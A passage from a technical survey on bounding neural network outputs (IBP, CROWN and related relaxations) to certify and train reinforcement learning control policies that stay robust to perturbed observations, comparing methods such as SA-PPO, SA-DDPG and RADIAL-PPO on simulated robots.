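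For the walker, the coefficients take up very little memory. Each observation needs two 6-by-64 matrices and one 6-by-17 matrix in each direction, or 1,740 numbers in total. In single precision, a batch of 256 observations needs less than 2 MB, or a few times that with the intermediate results PyTorch stores, so memory is no reason to prefer IBP for a policy of this size.

### What determines the gain

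IBP loses the cancellation between paths at any ε, whereas the backward pass loses tightness only at unstable ReLUs. Its improvement over IBP therefore depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable under IBP's ranges and how unstable they are.

A rough calculation for the walker assumes that the policy has no biases and random Gaussian weights, with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, and that the normalised readings are independent with standard deviation 1. The pre-activation range of an average neuron in the first hidden layer then has a radius of 4.7ε. In the second hidden layer, the true radius is again about 4.7ε, but IBP gives 21ε. The pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which can be used to estimate how many ranges include zero and how much slack their lines add. The table uses a lower slope of 0 and takes the true width of a torque's range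 from the policy's gradient.

| ε | Unstable in second layer, IBP ranges | Unstable, true ranges | IBP width ÷ true width | IBP+backward | Full CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12% | 3% | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 54% | 13% | 20 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 26% | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |

IBP's limits are about 20 times too wide at every radius. At ε = 0.01 the backward pass removes almost all of this excess, because most neurons are stable. At ε = 0.1 it only halves the width. At an unstable neuron, the gap between the two lines is on average half the width of IBP's interval, so when nearly every neuron is unstable, about half the width remains. Full CROWN does much better at the larger radii because its ranges for the second layer are close to the true ones.

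These averages are for untrained weights, and a trained policy could differ a lot in either direction. The trend with ε should hold more generally. Jafarpour and colleagues also note that, for neural network controllers, a smaller input interval makes the relaxation tighter.

The hybrid does worse in deeper networks because IBP's excess grows from layer to layer. In a third hidden layer with the same kind of weights, IBP's radius would be about 95ε, and half the neurons would be unstable at ε = 0.01, compared with 12% in the second layer.

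IBP training already makes the interval bounds fairly tight, so the backward pass can tighten them only slightly. The largest gains should come from policies trained without bounds, if ε is small enough that many neurons stay stable.

### Tightness on trained networks

auto_LiRPA comes with a script that bounds the outputs of a small image classifier with several methods. The network was trained on adversarially perturbed images, not with IBP. According to the library's *Examples* page, IBP's bounds on it are usually very loose, CROWN gives reasonably tight ones almost instantly, and optimised slopes give the tightest within a few seconds. The page gives no numbers, but this is the order one would expect for a network whose training loss did not include bounds.

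The best-known comparison of IBP and IBP+backward measures how well each works for training, not how tight its bounds are. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers with each method and found that IBP+backward gave lower verified error on all four CIFAR-10 architectures. On the seven-layer network, verified error fell from 69.56% to 66.62%, and error on unperturbed images fell from 57.95% to 53.71%. But they computed every verified error with IBP, and the last 1,100 of the 2,000 epochs in the IBP+backward runs used IBP alone. The result is therefore evidence that the backward pass helps early in training.

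Their experiments on language come closer to testing the bounds. The task was to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative when an adversary could replace some words with synonyms. For a Transformer with ordinary training, the share of test sentences with a guaranteed correct label was:

| Words replaced | IBP | Linear bounds carried forward | The same plus a backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
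| Up to 1 | 0.6% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Up to 2 | 0.6% | 47.1% | 51.2% |
| Up to 6 | 0.6% | 35.0% | 38.7% |

The last two columns are for the same network, so the backward pass added about four percentage points. Looseness between layers accounts for only part of IBP's failure. IBP's version of the test also could not limit the number of replaced words, so it had to allow for replacing all of them. On a recurrent network with ordinary training, none of the three methods guaranteed more than 0.6%.

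After robust training, the difference almost disappeared. When up to six words could be replaced, the Transformer reached 76.6% with IBP and 77.4% with IBP+backward. The recurrent network reached 76.2% and 76.6%, a gap much smaller than the variation between training runs.

There is less evidence from control. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020) bounded the output of a network that models a robotic arm, splitting the input box into pieces and applying IBP or CROWN to each. Its best CROWN variant needed about a fifth of the computation of an earlier IBP method for the same accuracy. We cannot attribute that whole reduction to the backward pass, because the two methods split the box differently and the CROWN variant is not the hybrid.

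For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the most relevant result is still from Zhang and colleagues (2020), who computed torque ranges for ordinary DDPG policies and found that they were nearly full width. They give no IBP figure for comparison, but their result suggests that at the radii used in practice (0.05 or more), even a method tighter than IBP may be too loose to help on a policy with ordinary training. The table for random weights also supports this, with limits about seven times too wide at ε = 0.05.

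### A test on recurrent networks

Xie and Alanwar's November 2026 study is the most detailed comparison of IBP, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN on the same networks. It uses recurrent networks, which apply the same layers at every step and so behave like very deep networks when unrolled. This makes them a demanding test of interval ranges, and the results indicate what would happen with a policy that has memory.

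The networks classified film reviews and had two recurrent layers of width 64. In the first experiment, the networks had ordinary training. The input was 1,024 words of neutral text followed by a review, and the perturbation changed the numbers that represent a single word. The authors then searched for the certified radius, the largest perturbation for which a method could still guarantee the predicted label. They repeated the search with the perturbed word at different distances from the end. For two gated networks, a GRU and an LSTM, the median certified radii over 20 reviews were:

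| Network | Distance in words | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Full CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| GRU | 16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.042 |
| GRU | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| LSTM | 1 | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 16 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 |
| LSTM | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.066 |

A backward pass on the final output could not tighten the hidden ranges. When IBP's intervals grew from step to step, the linear bounds built from them became too loose to be useful, and CROWN-IBP failed along with IBP. Full CROWN replaced those ranges and kept a useful radius, but at a distance of 64 words, one bound on the GRU took 160 seconds, compared with 0.46 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

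The IBP column comes from the paper's code, which uses exact ranges for some combinations of operations that auto_LiRPA treats as independent. CROWN-IBP uses auto_LiRPA's looser intervals. This probably explains why CROWN-IBP did worse than IBP on the GRU but not on the LSTM, where the two versions of IBP agree. Rewriting the GRU's update in its other, mathematically equivalent form reduced CROWN-IBP's radius at distance 1 from 0.024 to 0.0047.

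The second experiment used networks trained with IBP and allowed every word to be replaced by its synonyms. It covered three newer recurrent designs (Mamba, minGRU and a real-valued S4D), with three training runs each. Across the nine networks, the authors' own IBP guaranteed the correct label for 38.5% to 59% of 200 reviews, and CROWN-IBP for only 9% to 48%. CROWN-IBP certified no review that the authors' IBP had missed. The library's IBP uses the same interval rules as CROWN-IBP, and compared with it, CROWN-IBP certified 1 to 4 percentage points more reviews on the minGRU networks, 0 to 2.5 more on S4D, and 1.5 to 3.5 fewer on Mamba. For these IBP-trained networks, better interval rules therefore helped far more than a backward pass.

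The authors fixed their predictions before the main runs, and not all of them came true:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| On gated networks, CROWN-IBP's radius at distance 128 is less than a thousandth of its radius at distance 1 | Held; it certified nothing from distance 64 on |
| On gated networks, full CROWN keeps a tenth of its radius at distance 64 for at least 80% of reviews | Held for every review |
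| Full CROWN's time grows at least as fast as distance to the power 1.5 | Held for the GRU and LSTM (about 1.95); failed for the three newer designs (1.38 to 1.48) |
| After IBP training, CROWN-IBP certifies at most 3 points more than their IBP | Held |
| One CROWN-IBP bound takes at least five times as long as one IBP bound in the library | Failed; it took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long |
| Optimised slopes add at most a fifth of full CROWN's gain over IBP | Not testable; the runs gave no usable bounds |

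The hybrid's backward pass took less time than predicted, and less than the IBP pass before it. The first two results matter more for choosing a method. For a policy with memory, unrolled over dozens of steps, CROWN-IBP is likely to give bounds no more useful than IBP's. A walker policy with only two hidden layers should be much less affected.

### When to use a tighter method

For a policy with two hidden layers of 64, full CROWN, the next step up from the hybrid, takes about 2.8 times as many multiplications. This difference hardly matters when checking a trained policy at a few thousand observations, and full CROWN is the better choice there. The hybrid's lighter computation matters when training requires millions of bounds, or when the policy is deeper.

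#### Optimised slopes

Sosnin and Tsay (2024) note in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* that once α-CROWN's slope optimization has fully converged, its bounds match those of a linear program that keeps both linear lower bounds for every ReLU. That program is still a relaxation, so the bounds are not exact.

Optimising only the slopes for the walker's final limits takes about as much computation as 700 forward passes, assuming 20 steps and gradients that each take twice as much computation as the bound. On Xie and Alanwar's GRU and LSTM, 20 steps took about 45 times as long as one run of CROWN. With the perturbed word at distance 1, the median certified radius on the GRU was 0.115 with optimisation and 0.100 without it. On the LSTM it was 0.221 with optimisation and 0.133 without it, but the optimised figures for both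 networks come from only five reviews. This search is reasonable for the few observations where full CROWN just misses a required limit, but not inside a training loop.

#### Splitting the problem

Branch-and-bound divides a problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. As Marzari and colleagues explain, a verifier can split either the input box or an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases. It stops when it has verified every piece or found a counterexample. To bound a torque from above, the verifier takes the highest upper bound over all the pieces and keeps splitting the piece that produced it.

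In the example policy, IBP+backward gives an upper limit of 1.4 when the true maximum is 1.3. Cutting the range of x₁ in half and bounding each half separately lowers the limit to 1.35. Also cutting x₂ in half gives four pieces and a limit of 1.325. Full CROWN reaches 1.3 without any splitting, so it is usually worth improving the hidden ranges first. Splitting also takes a lot of computation when there are many readings. Halving each of the walker's 17 readings once would produce 131,072 pieces, so a practical method can split only selected readings or neurons.

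Sosnin and Tsay describe how to write a ReLU controller as a mixed-integer program, which can be solved exactly. A variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is off or on. The solver needs a range for every neuron, and tighter ranges generally make it faster. Most such studies use IBP to compute them. In the random walker policy at ε = 0.05, IBP's ranges leave about 43 of the 128 ReLUs unstable, while full CROWN's leave about 19. Stable ReLUs need no 0–1 variable, so using CROWN reduces the number of on–off combinations from 2⁴³ (about nine trillion) to 2¹⁹ (about half a million) before the solver starts. Controllers that imitate an optimal controller for a simple linear system typically need fewer than 100 neurons, and for those an exact answer at selected observations is realistic.

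#### Giving up certainty

Marzari and colleagues replace worst-case hidden ranges with ranges estimated from random samples, which makes sense for large networks. Their method found tolerated perturbations up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those from two earlier probabilistic methods. The basic sampling theorem limits how often an input can fall outside an estimated range but not how far outside, so they also use extreme value theory to bound the size of the error.

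Sampling is a poor choice for the walker. Each of the 4,600 samples needed for a single neuron takes a forward pass, which adds up to more than 100 times the computation of full CROWN. By the simplest argument, 99% confidence in all 64 second-layer ranges together requires about 8,800 samples, and the resulting bounds would still not be sound. Sampling becomes attractive when a network has so many hidden neurons that a backward pass for each would take more computation than the samples.

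#### Changing the policy instead

Fingerhut and colleagues avoid choosing a bounding method by changing the network. They compute the output as the difference of two subnetworks whose outputs never decrease when an input increases. The upper limit is then the first subnetwork's output at the top corner of the input box minus the second's at the bottom corner, and swapping the corners gives the lower limit. This takes two forward passes at any depth, and training can directly penalise the gap between the limits.

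In tests on simple functions and simulated physical systems, computing these limits was orders of magnitude faster than computing CROWN's. On deep networks, the limits were also tighter than CROWN's, but 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's. Restricting the weights slightly lowered accuracy on a pendulum, from an R² of 0.994 to 0.988 with three layers.

Training also cannot narrow the limits below a minimum width. If a torque rises by 0.5 and then falls by 0.5 as one reading increases, its true range is 0.5 wide, but the limits must be at least 1 apart. The method requires training a new policy with this structure, so it cannot bound an existing walker.

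## Training policies whose actions change little

If a policy's bounds are too wide to be useful, one can train a new policy with a penalty on how much its actions can change. Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this for PPO and DDPG. Their versions, SA-PPO and SA-DDPG (SA for state-adversarial), add to the ordinary training loss a term that grows with the largest change in the action that an allowed perturbation can cause.

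### The theorem behind the penalty

The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted reward that the policy collects on average from s onwards. Let Ṽ(s) be the same quantity when the worst possible adversary perturbs every observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step, and D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The proof treats the attacked policy as another policy in the original environment, then applies an existing result from constrained policy optimisation that bounds the difference in value between two policies whose action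 distributions are close.

Both algorithms used γ = 0.99, which makes the constant α about 19,800 times R_max. But discounted rewards add up to at most 100 R_max in absolute value, so no attack can reduce the total by more than 200 R_max. The theorem is therefore informative only when the total variation distance stays below about 0.01 at every state. It gives a reason to penalise changes in the action distribution, but not a practical guarantee on the reward.

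A policy that ignores its observation makes the right-hand side zero, so an attack can't lower its reward, but it may perform badly. In a three-state example from the paper, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every state, but an adversary that can swap any state for any other reduces this to 0. A policy that tosses a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. The penalty therefore needs a weight, κ, that sets how much ordinary reward training may give up for steadier actions.

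### The penalties for PPO and DDPG

Total variation distance has no simple formula for most distributions, so for PPO the paper bounds it through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D_TV ≤ √(½ D_KL).

PPO's Gaussian has a mean μ(s) that depends on the observation and a covariance Σ that does not. When two Gaussians share the same covariance, the terms of the KL divergence that compare covariances cancel, which leaves

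D_KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

Since Σ is diagonal, the divergence is half the sum of (change in mean torque ÷ standard deviation)² over the torques. For example, if one torque has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its mean moves by 0.1, the divergence is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The inequality then limits the total variation distance to 0.1, and the exact value is 0.08. Halving the standard deviation would quadruple the divergence, so the same shift in the mean changes the action distribution more when the policy is less random.

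The PPO penalty takes the largest such divergence over the allowed perturbations at each state the agent visited, and sums them. The theorem uses the maximum over all states, which is infeasible to compute for a walking robot and would be harder to optimise.

DDPG's policy outputs a single action with no randomness. Two different actions then count as distributions that do not overlap, and the total variation distance is 1 however close the actions are. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by analysing a smoothed policy, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each torque. For small changes, the distance between two smoothed policies is proportional to

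‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂ / σ.

The DDPG penalty is therefore the largest Euclidean change in the action at each state, summed over a batch of states. The noise is needed only for the argument, so training can leave it out.

PPO's penalty squares the change in action, so its gradient with respect to the change shrinks as the change approaches zero, while DDPG's penalty is proportional to the change and its gradient stays the same size. The penalty weights κ also differ greatly in scale, with search ranges of 0.003 to 1 for PPO and 30 to 1,000 for DDPG on the larger robots.

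### Two ways to estimate the worst perturbation

Both penalties contain a maximum over ŝ that has no exact, cheap solution. IBP+backward replaces it with an upper bound. Suppose the pass gives limits lᵢ and uᵢ on torque i. The torque can then move by at most

cᵢ = max(uᵢ − πᵢ(s), πᵢ(s) − lᵢ).

At that state, the PPO penalty is at most half the sum of (cᵢ/σᵢ)², and the DDPG penalty is at most the square root of the sum of cᵢ². auto_LiRPA can also bound the whole penalty directly as a function, which is how the paper describes using the library.

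The alternative is to search with SGLD for a perturbation that changes the action a lot, and use the change it finds. SA-PPO ran ten search steps of length ε/10 from the true observation, and SA-DDPG ran five of length ε/5. The largest possible change lies between the SGLD estimate and the relaxation's bound, so training that lowers the estimate doesn't necessarily lower the largest change, while training that lowers the bound guarantees a tighter limit on it.

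If training lowers the relaxation's bound to 0.1, the action can change by at most 0.1, whereas with an SGLD estimate of 0.1 it may still change by 0.5 at a perturbation that the search missed. However, minimizing the upper bound does not necessarily find the policy with the smallest true change, because some of the reduction comes from removing slack in the bound, which restricts the policy without making its actions steadier.

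SGLD's gradient lowers the change in action at one perturbed observation, and the next search may find another, whereas the relaxation's gradient lowers a bound on the change over the whole input box. When every neuron is stable, penalising this bound amounts to penalising the policy's total sensitivity to its 17 readings.

### Why the authors avoided plain IBP

Zhang and colleagues rejected IBP, the relaxation that needs the least computation, because its bounds are very loose and earlier work had reported that training with it was unstable and hard to reproduce. They chose IBP+backward because its bounds are much tighter and it is still only a few times slower than a forward pass.

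Their training did use interval bounds, however. Following the CROWN-IBP paper, it mixed the two kinds of bound with a weight β:

bound = β × (backward bound) + (1 − β) × (interval bound).

The usual schedule lowers β from 1 to 0 during training, as Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) describe in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. Training therefore relies mainly on bounds from the backward pass while the intervals are wide, and on IBP bounds once they have narrowed.

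The perturbation radius ε also follows a schedule, so the agent can start learning the task before the penalty reaches full strength. With ε = 0 the penalty vanishes and the agent trains as usual. SA-PPO raises ε linearly to its final value over the first three quarters of training, so a walker trained for 976 iterations reaches ε = 0.05 after 732 of them. SA-DDPG trains for a million steps with no penalty, raises ε over the next 500,000 and holds it constant for the last 500,000.

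In the released SA-DDPG code, Zhang, Chen and colleagues include a setting that starts β at 0, which turns off the backward part and leaves plain IBP. This implies that β normally ends at 0. They warn that this version takes less compute but will probably need more training iterations to make up for IBP's instability. They say they reported results only for IBP+backward because comparing relaxations was not their main aim. They therefore chose IBP+backward based on experience with image classifiers, and their experiments do not show that a policy with two small hidden layers would have trained worse with IBP alone.

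### Rewards under attack

The experiments used simulated robots, among them the walker, Hopper, a humanoid with 376 observed numbers and the four-legged Ant. The authors kept the settings already tuned for ordinary PPO and DDPG and searched only over κ. They then attacked each finished policy in five ways, over 50 episodes each:

- A random attack picks any allowed perturbation.
- A critic attack looks for one that lowers the value estimated by a network from training.
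- The maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses SGLD to move the action as far as possible, so it searches for the same quantity that the penalty limits.
- The Robust Sarsa attack first learns its own estimate of how good each action is for the finished policy, then looks for a perturbation that triggers a bad action.
- The last attack combines Robust Sarsa and MAD.

Each cell below gives the average reward without an attack, then under whichever of the five attacks hurt that policy most.

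| Algorithm and robot | ε | Ordinary training | SGLD penalty | IBP+backward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2D | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
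| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2D | 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

Both penalties increased reward under attack on every robot, and usually reduced reward without an attack only slightly or not at all. On the humanoid, they raised reward without an attack by more than 1,000 points. Attacking the agent during training was much less effective. When the critic attack perturbed half of the training steps, the PPO walker earned a reward of −11 even without an attack.

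The comparison between SGLD and the relaxation is less clear. SGLD did better under attack in six of the eight rows, including all three for PPO. Each PPO figure comes from one trained agent, and the walker's reward varied a lot between episodes (standard deviations of 1,205 and 667, against a gap of 392), so I think that row is weak evidence. The humanoid's gap of almost 1,400 points is stronger evidence of a real difference. It may arise because the humanoid's bounds add up possible errors in 376 readings, which could make the penalty looser.

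Each DDPG result is for the median-performing agent from 11 training runs. Training with the relaxation gave clearly better results on the pendulum, where the agent kept its full reward under every attack, and on the walker, although there the standard deviation between episodes was as large as the average reward.

The ordinary pendulum policy's reward also depended heavily on which attack was used. Four of the five attacks left it at 1,000, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 92.

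### How far the certified actions can move

Training on the relaxation also produces a policy with useful bounds. For DDPG, the paper reports an upper limit on the Euclidean change in the action and the guaranteed range of a single action on a scale from −1 to 1, both averaged over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Change, ordinary | Change, SA-DDPG | Range, ordinary | Range, SA-DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
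| Ant | 3.97 | 0.18 | 1.39 | 0.057 |
| Hopper | 2.61 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.025 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.787 |
| Reacher | 1.49 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.142 |
| Walker2D | 2.48 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.050 |

For ordinary policies, the average ranges are wide but somewhat below the full width of 2. Full CROWN produced the bounds for these policies, and plain IBP produced those for the SA-DDPG ones. The walker's range is 16 times narrower under SA-DDPG, even though IBP is the looser method. This fits a training schedule that ends on IBP, since the network has learned weights that suit interval bounds. The table covers only policies trained with the relaxation, so it doesn't show whether SGLD training would also have narrowed the bounds.

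A policy can keep a high reward under attack even when its bounds are wide. The pendulum policy has by far the widest guaranteed range of the five SA-DDPG policies, barely narrower than that of the ordinary policy, yet no attack reduced its reward. Evidently, a pendulum can stay upright while its controller's force varies a lot.

For PPO, the paper bounds the KL divergence instead. Training lowered this bound from about 32 to 0.12 on Hopper and to 0.098 on the walker, and from 925,140 to 3.5 on the humanoid. A bound of 0.098 limits the total variation distance to about 0.22, which is still too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about the walker's reward. The theorem needs a distance of roughly 0.01, which would take a KL divergence about 480 times smaller.

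### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

For image classifiers, IBP often trains better networks than IBP+backward, and IBP+backward better ones than full CROWN, even though the relaxations get tighter in that order and a tighter relaxation has less slack to penalise. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on handwritten digits with several relaxations, then counted the test images guaranteed with each at ε = 0.3. They scored each relaxation's tightness on a network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of guaranteed images against ε, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

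| Bound in the training loss | Tightness | Images guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| IBP+backward throughout (β = 1) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| Full CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

In five other combinations of dataset and network, IBP+backward beat IBP only once, by 41.1% to 40.4%.

hBox carries affine layers exactly but uses IBP's flat lines at unstable ReLUs. It is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. If training always found the best possible weights, hBox could therefore never end up with fewer guaranteed images than IBP. It did, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights for the tighter bound.

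#### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues trace this to two properties of the loss. One is that some bounds jump when the area rule switches a slope, as the lower limit of the example policy did in an earlier section. The gradient does not reflect these jumps, so a training step can lead to much worse weights.

Keeping the slope constant does not remove every jump. Always using slope 1 introduced new jumps where a neuron switches off completely. Slope 0 causes them where a neuron becomes active for every allowed input, because its lower line changes from 0 to z. IBP and parallel lines have no such jumps.

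One experiment deliberately loosened IBP to test the effect of jumps separately. Widening every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU lowered the share of guaranteed digits to 80.0%. A version with a few jumps was tighter and did slightly better, at 81.8%. A version with very many jumps was about as tight as the one with a few, but reached only 57.0%. Extra tightness can evidently make up for a few jumps, but not for thousands.

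#### Sensitivity to the weights

The other property is how irregularly a bound changes when the weights change a little. If the first layer's weights shift by δ times a fixed direction, IBP's limits are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN's chords have slopes u/(u − l), so δ appears in both numerator and denominator, and each further layer multiplies and adds such fractions. The limits become ratios of polynomials. By the paper's formulas, their degree can reach 8,256 for IBP+backward and 24,576 for full CROWN in a network with two hidden layers of 64. These are worst cases, but such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

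The parallel-line relaxation is continuous but still trained poorly, which suggests that sensitivity alone can make training worse. None of the modified relaxations in the study beat IBP, because improving one property usually made another worse.

#### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sensitivity in the loss cause tighter relaxations to train worse networks than looser ones, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over weights with added Gaussian noise. This average is continuous even when the original loss jumps, but it can't be computed exactly, so they used two methods to approximate its gradient. PGPE estimates the gradient from the loss at 256 noisy copies of the network, while RGS averages ordinary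 gradients at two noisy copies. RGS is up to 40 times faster, but when the loss has jumps, its average may not equal the gradient of the smoothed loss.

For a small network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the guaranteed share of images was:

| Bound in the training loss | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| IBP+backward | 88.8% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Full CROWN | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

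With smoothing, training with the tighter bounds produces better networks. A strong separate verifier checked all these networks, so the differences are not due to how well each bound certifies its own network. In one test, smoothing with noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁶ left the local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely.

At larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients still did better, certifying 77.2% of digits at ε = 0.3, while the best result with smoothing in that comparison was 74.3%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations require the stronger restriction IBP puts on a network. They also leave open whether jumps and sensitivity are the whole explanation.

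The paradox does not always hold. With ordinary gradients, a five-layer network on small colour photographs at ε = 2/255 reached 45.4% with IBP and 53.2% with full CROWN. Smoothing raised the CROWN result by less than two points.

#### What this means for SA-PPO

Lowering β to 0 during training can avoid the paradox. Jovanović and colleagues distinguish training on the backward bound alone, which did worse than IBP, from the usual scheme of lowering β to 0, which often does better. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG also lower β to 0. Keeping β at 1 to get a tighter penalty may therefore produce a worse policy.

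It is less clear whether full CROWN would train better policies than the hybrid. Policy networks are shallow, and the perturbation radii are often small compared with the normal spread of the readings, which should favour tight bounds. But the evidence comes from classification losses and may not carry over to SA-PPO, which penalises a squared change in torque. PPO's gradients are also much noisier than a classifier's, which may hide some of the jumps or make them worse.

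### RADIAL-PPO: a worst-case loss from plain intervals

SA-PPO penalises every change in the action, including harmless ones. RADIAL, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), instead puts the bounds inside PPO's own loss.

For each action that the agent tried, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. The loss raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. RADIAL-PPO adds a second copy of this loss with pessimistic probabilities. This copy uses a lower bound on the action's probability density over all allowed perturbations when the advantage is positive, and an upper bound when it is negative. The total loss is a weighted average of the ordinary and pessimistic losses.

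These density bounds come from limits on the Gaussian's mean. Suppose a torque has a standard deviation of 0.5, its mean is 0 at the true observation, and the perturbed mean lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The agent tried a torque of 0.2. The density at 0.2 is lowest when the mean is as far away as possible, at −0.1, and highest when the mean is also 0.2. Compared with the unperturbed policy, the density can fall by about 10% or rise by about 8%. Training is meant to reduce the possible fall if 0.2 was a good action, or the possible rise if it was a bad one.

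Oikarinen and colleagues computed the limits on the mean with plain IBP to save time, the very choice that SA-PPO's authors had avoided. They trained both kinds of policy for about four million steps and attacked them with MAD:

| Robot | ε | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0 | 3,635 | 3,776 | 5,252 |
| Walker2D | 0.075 | 1,283 | 3,264 | 4,475 |
| Hopper | 0 | 2,741 | 3,585 | 3,737 |
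| Hopper | 0.075 | 1,524 | 3,165 | 3,252 |
| Half Cheetah | 0 | 5,566 | 4,175 | 4,724 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.15 | 1,484 | 4,173 | 4,009 |

Plain IBP can evidently train good continuous-control policies, so the instability reported for classifiers does not prevent this, at least with this loss. But we cannot tell from the comparison which bound is better, because the losses also differ. The attack is also mild. In the SA-PPO paper's tests, the Hopper policy trained with the relaxation earned a reward of 3,443 under MAD but only 1,236 under Robust Sarsa. RADIAL-PPO's lead might shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

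For discrete actions, RADIAL instead penalises overlap between the intervals around the actions' scores, and gives more weight to overlaps between actions of very different quality. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a radio that picks its channel, power and modulation from noisy measurements of a jammer. Training compresses the score intervals until the best action's interval no longer overlaps the others. In simulations, performance then stayed completely stable for measurement errors within the chosen limit. This approach does not apply to torques, which have no separate scores.

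### Does pruning a policy make it steadier?

Pruning a policy, which means setting some of its weights to zero, can also reduce its reaction to errors. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that pruning never worsens a certain bound on the reward lost to an observation attacker. The bound starts from the same theorem as SA-PPO, then limits the change in the action by multiplying one norm per weight matrix. Removing a weight cannot increase any of these norms or their product.

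The theorem applies only to this bound, so the true change in the action can still grow. In the example policy, two paths from x₁ to h₁ − h₂ cancel. Deleting the weight from x₁ to h₂ lowers the first matrix's norm from 2 to 1.73 but leaves the other path uncancelled, so the true range of the action widens from 0.4 to 0.65. IBP's range narrows from 0.8 to 0.75 because its calculation ignores the cancellation. Bounds that ignore cancellation can therefore tighten while the policy becomes more sensitive.

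The experimental results are more encouraging than this example. They are averages over five runs of PPO with gradual pruning during training, with and without the SA penalty. Removing 30–50% of the weights gave the best balance between ordinary reward and reward under attack on Hopper and the walker, and removing 50–70% did so on Half Cheetah. At these levels, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of an unpruned policy trained with the SA penalty. On the walker, robustness collapsed once pruning passed 50%. Adding the SA penalty to a pruned Hopper policy helped against Robust Sarsa and random perturbations but made almost no difference against the attack that used the value network.

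## Estimating the worst long-term reward from the action bounds

The penalties in SA-PPO and SA-DDPG limit how far an action can move in one step, regardless of how that movement affects later rewards. A policy that takes the agent close to a trap can therefore stay fragile even if its actions hardly change. To address this, Liang and colleagues developed worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), which uses bounds on the action to estimate the lowest long-term reward an attacker can cause and trains the policy to raise that estimate.

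The more direct way to estimate this reward is to train an attacker. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the attacker's actions are perturbed observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Their trained attacker, SA-RL, made simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots run backwards. Their defence, ATLA, trains the agent and the attacker in turn. A later attack, PA-AD, picks a harmful target action and then looks for an allowed observation that moves the agent towards it. PA-ATLA trains agents against PA-AD.

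These attackers must be trained through their own interactions with the environment. They also give only an upper bound on the worst-case reward, since a stronger attacker may lower the reward further. WocaR-RL trains no attacker and tries to bound the worst-case reward from below.

### The worst-attack Bellman operator

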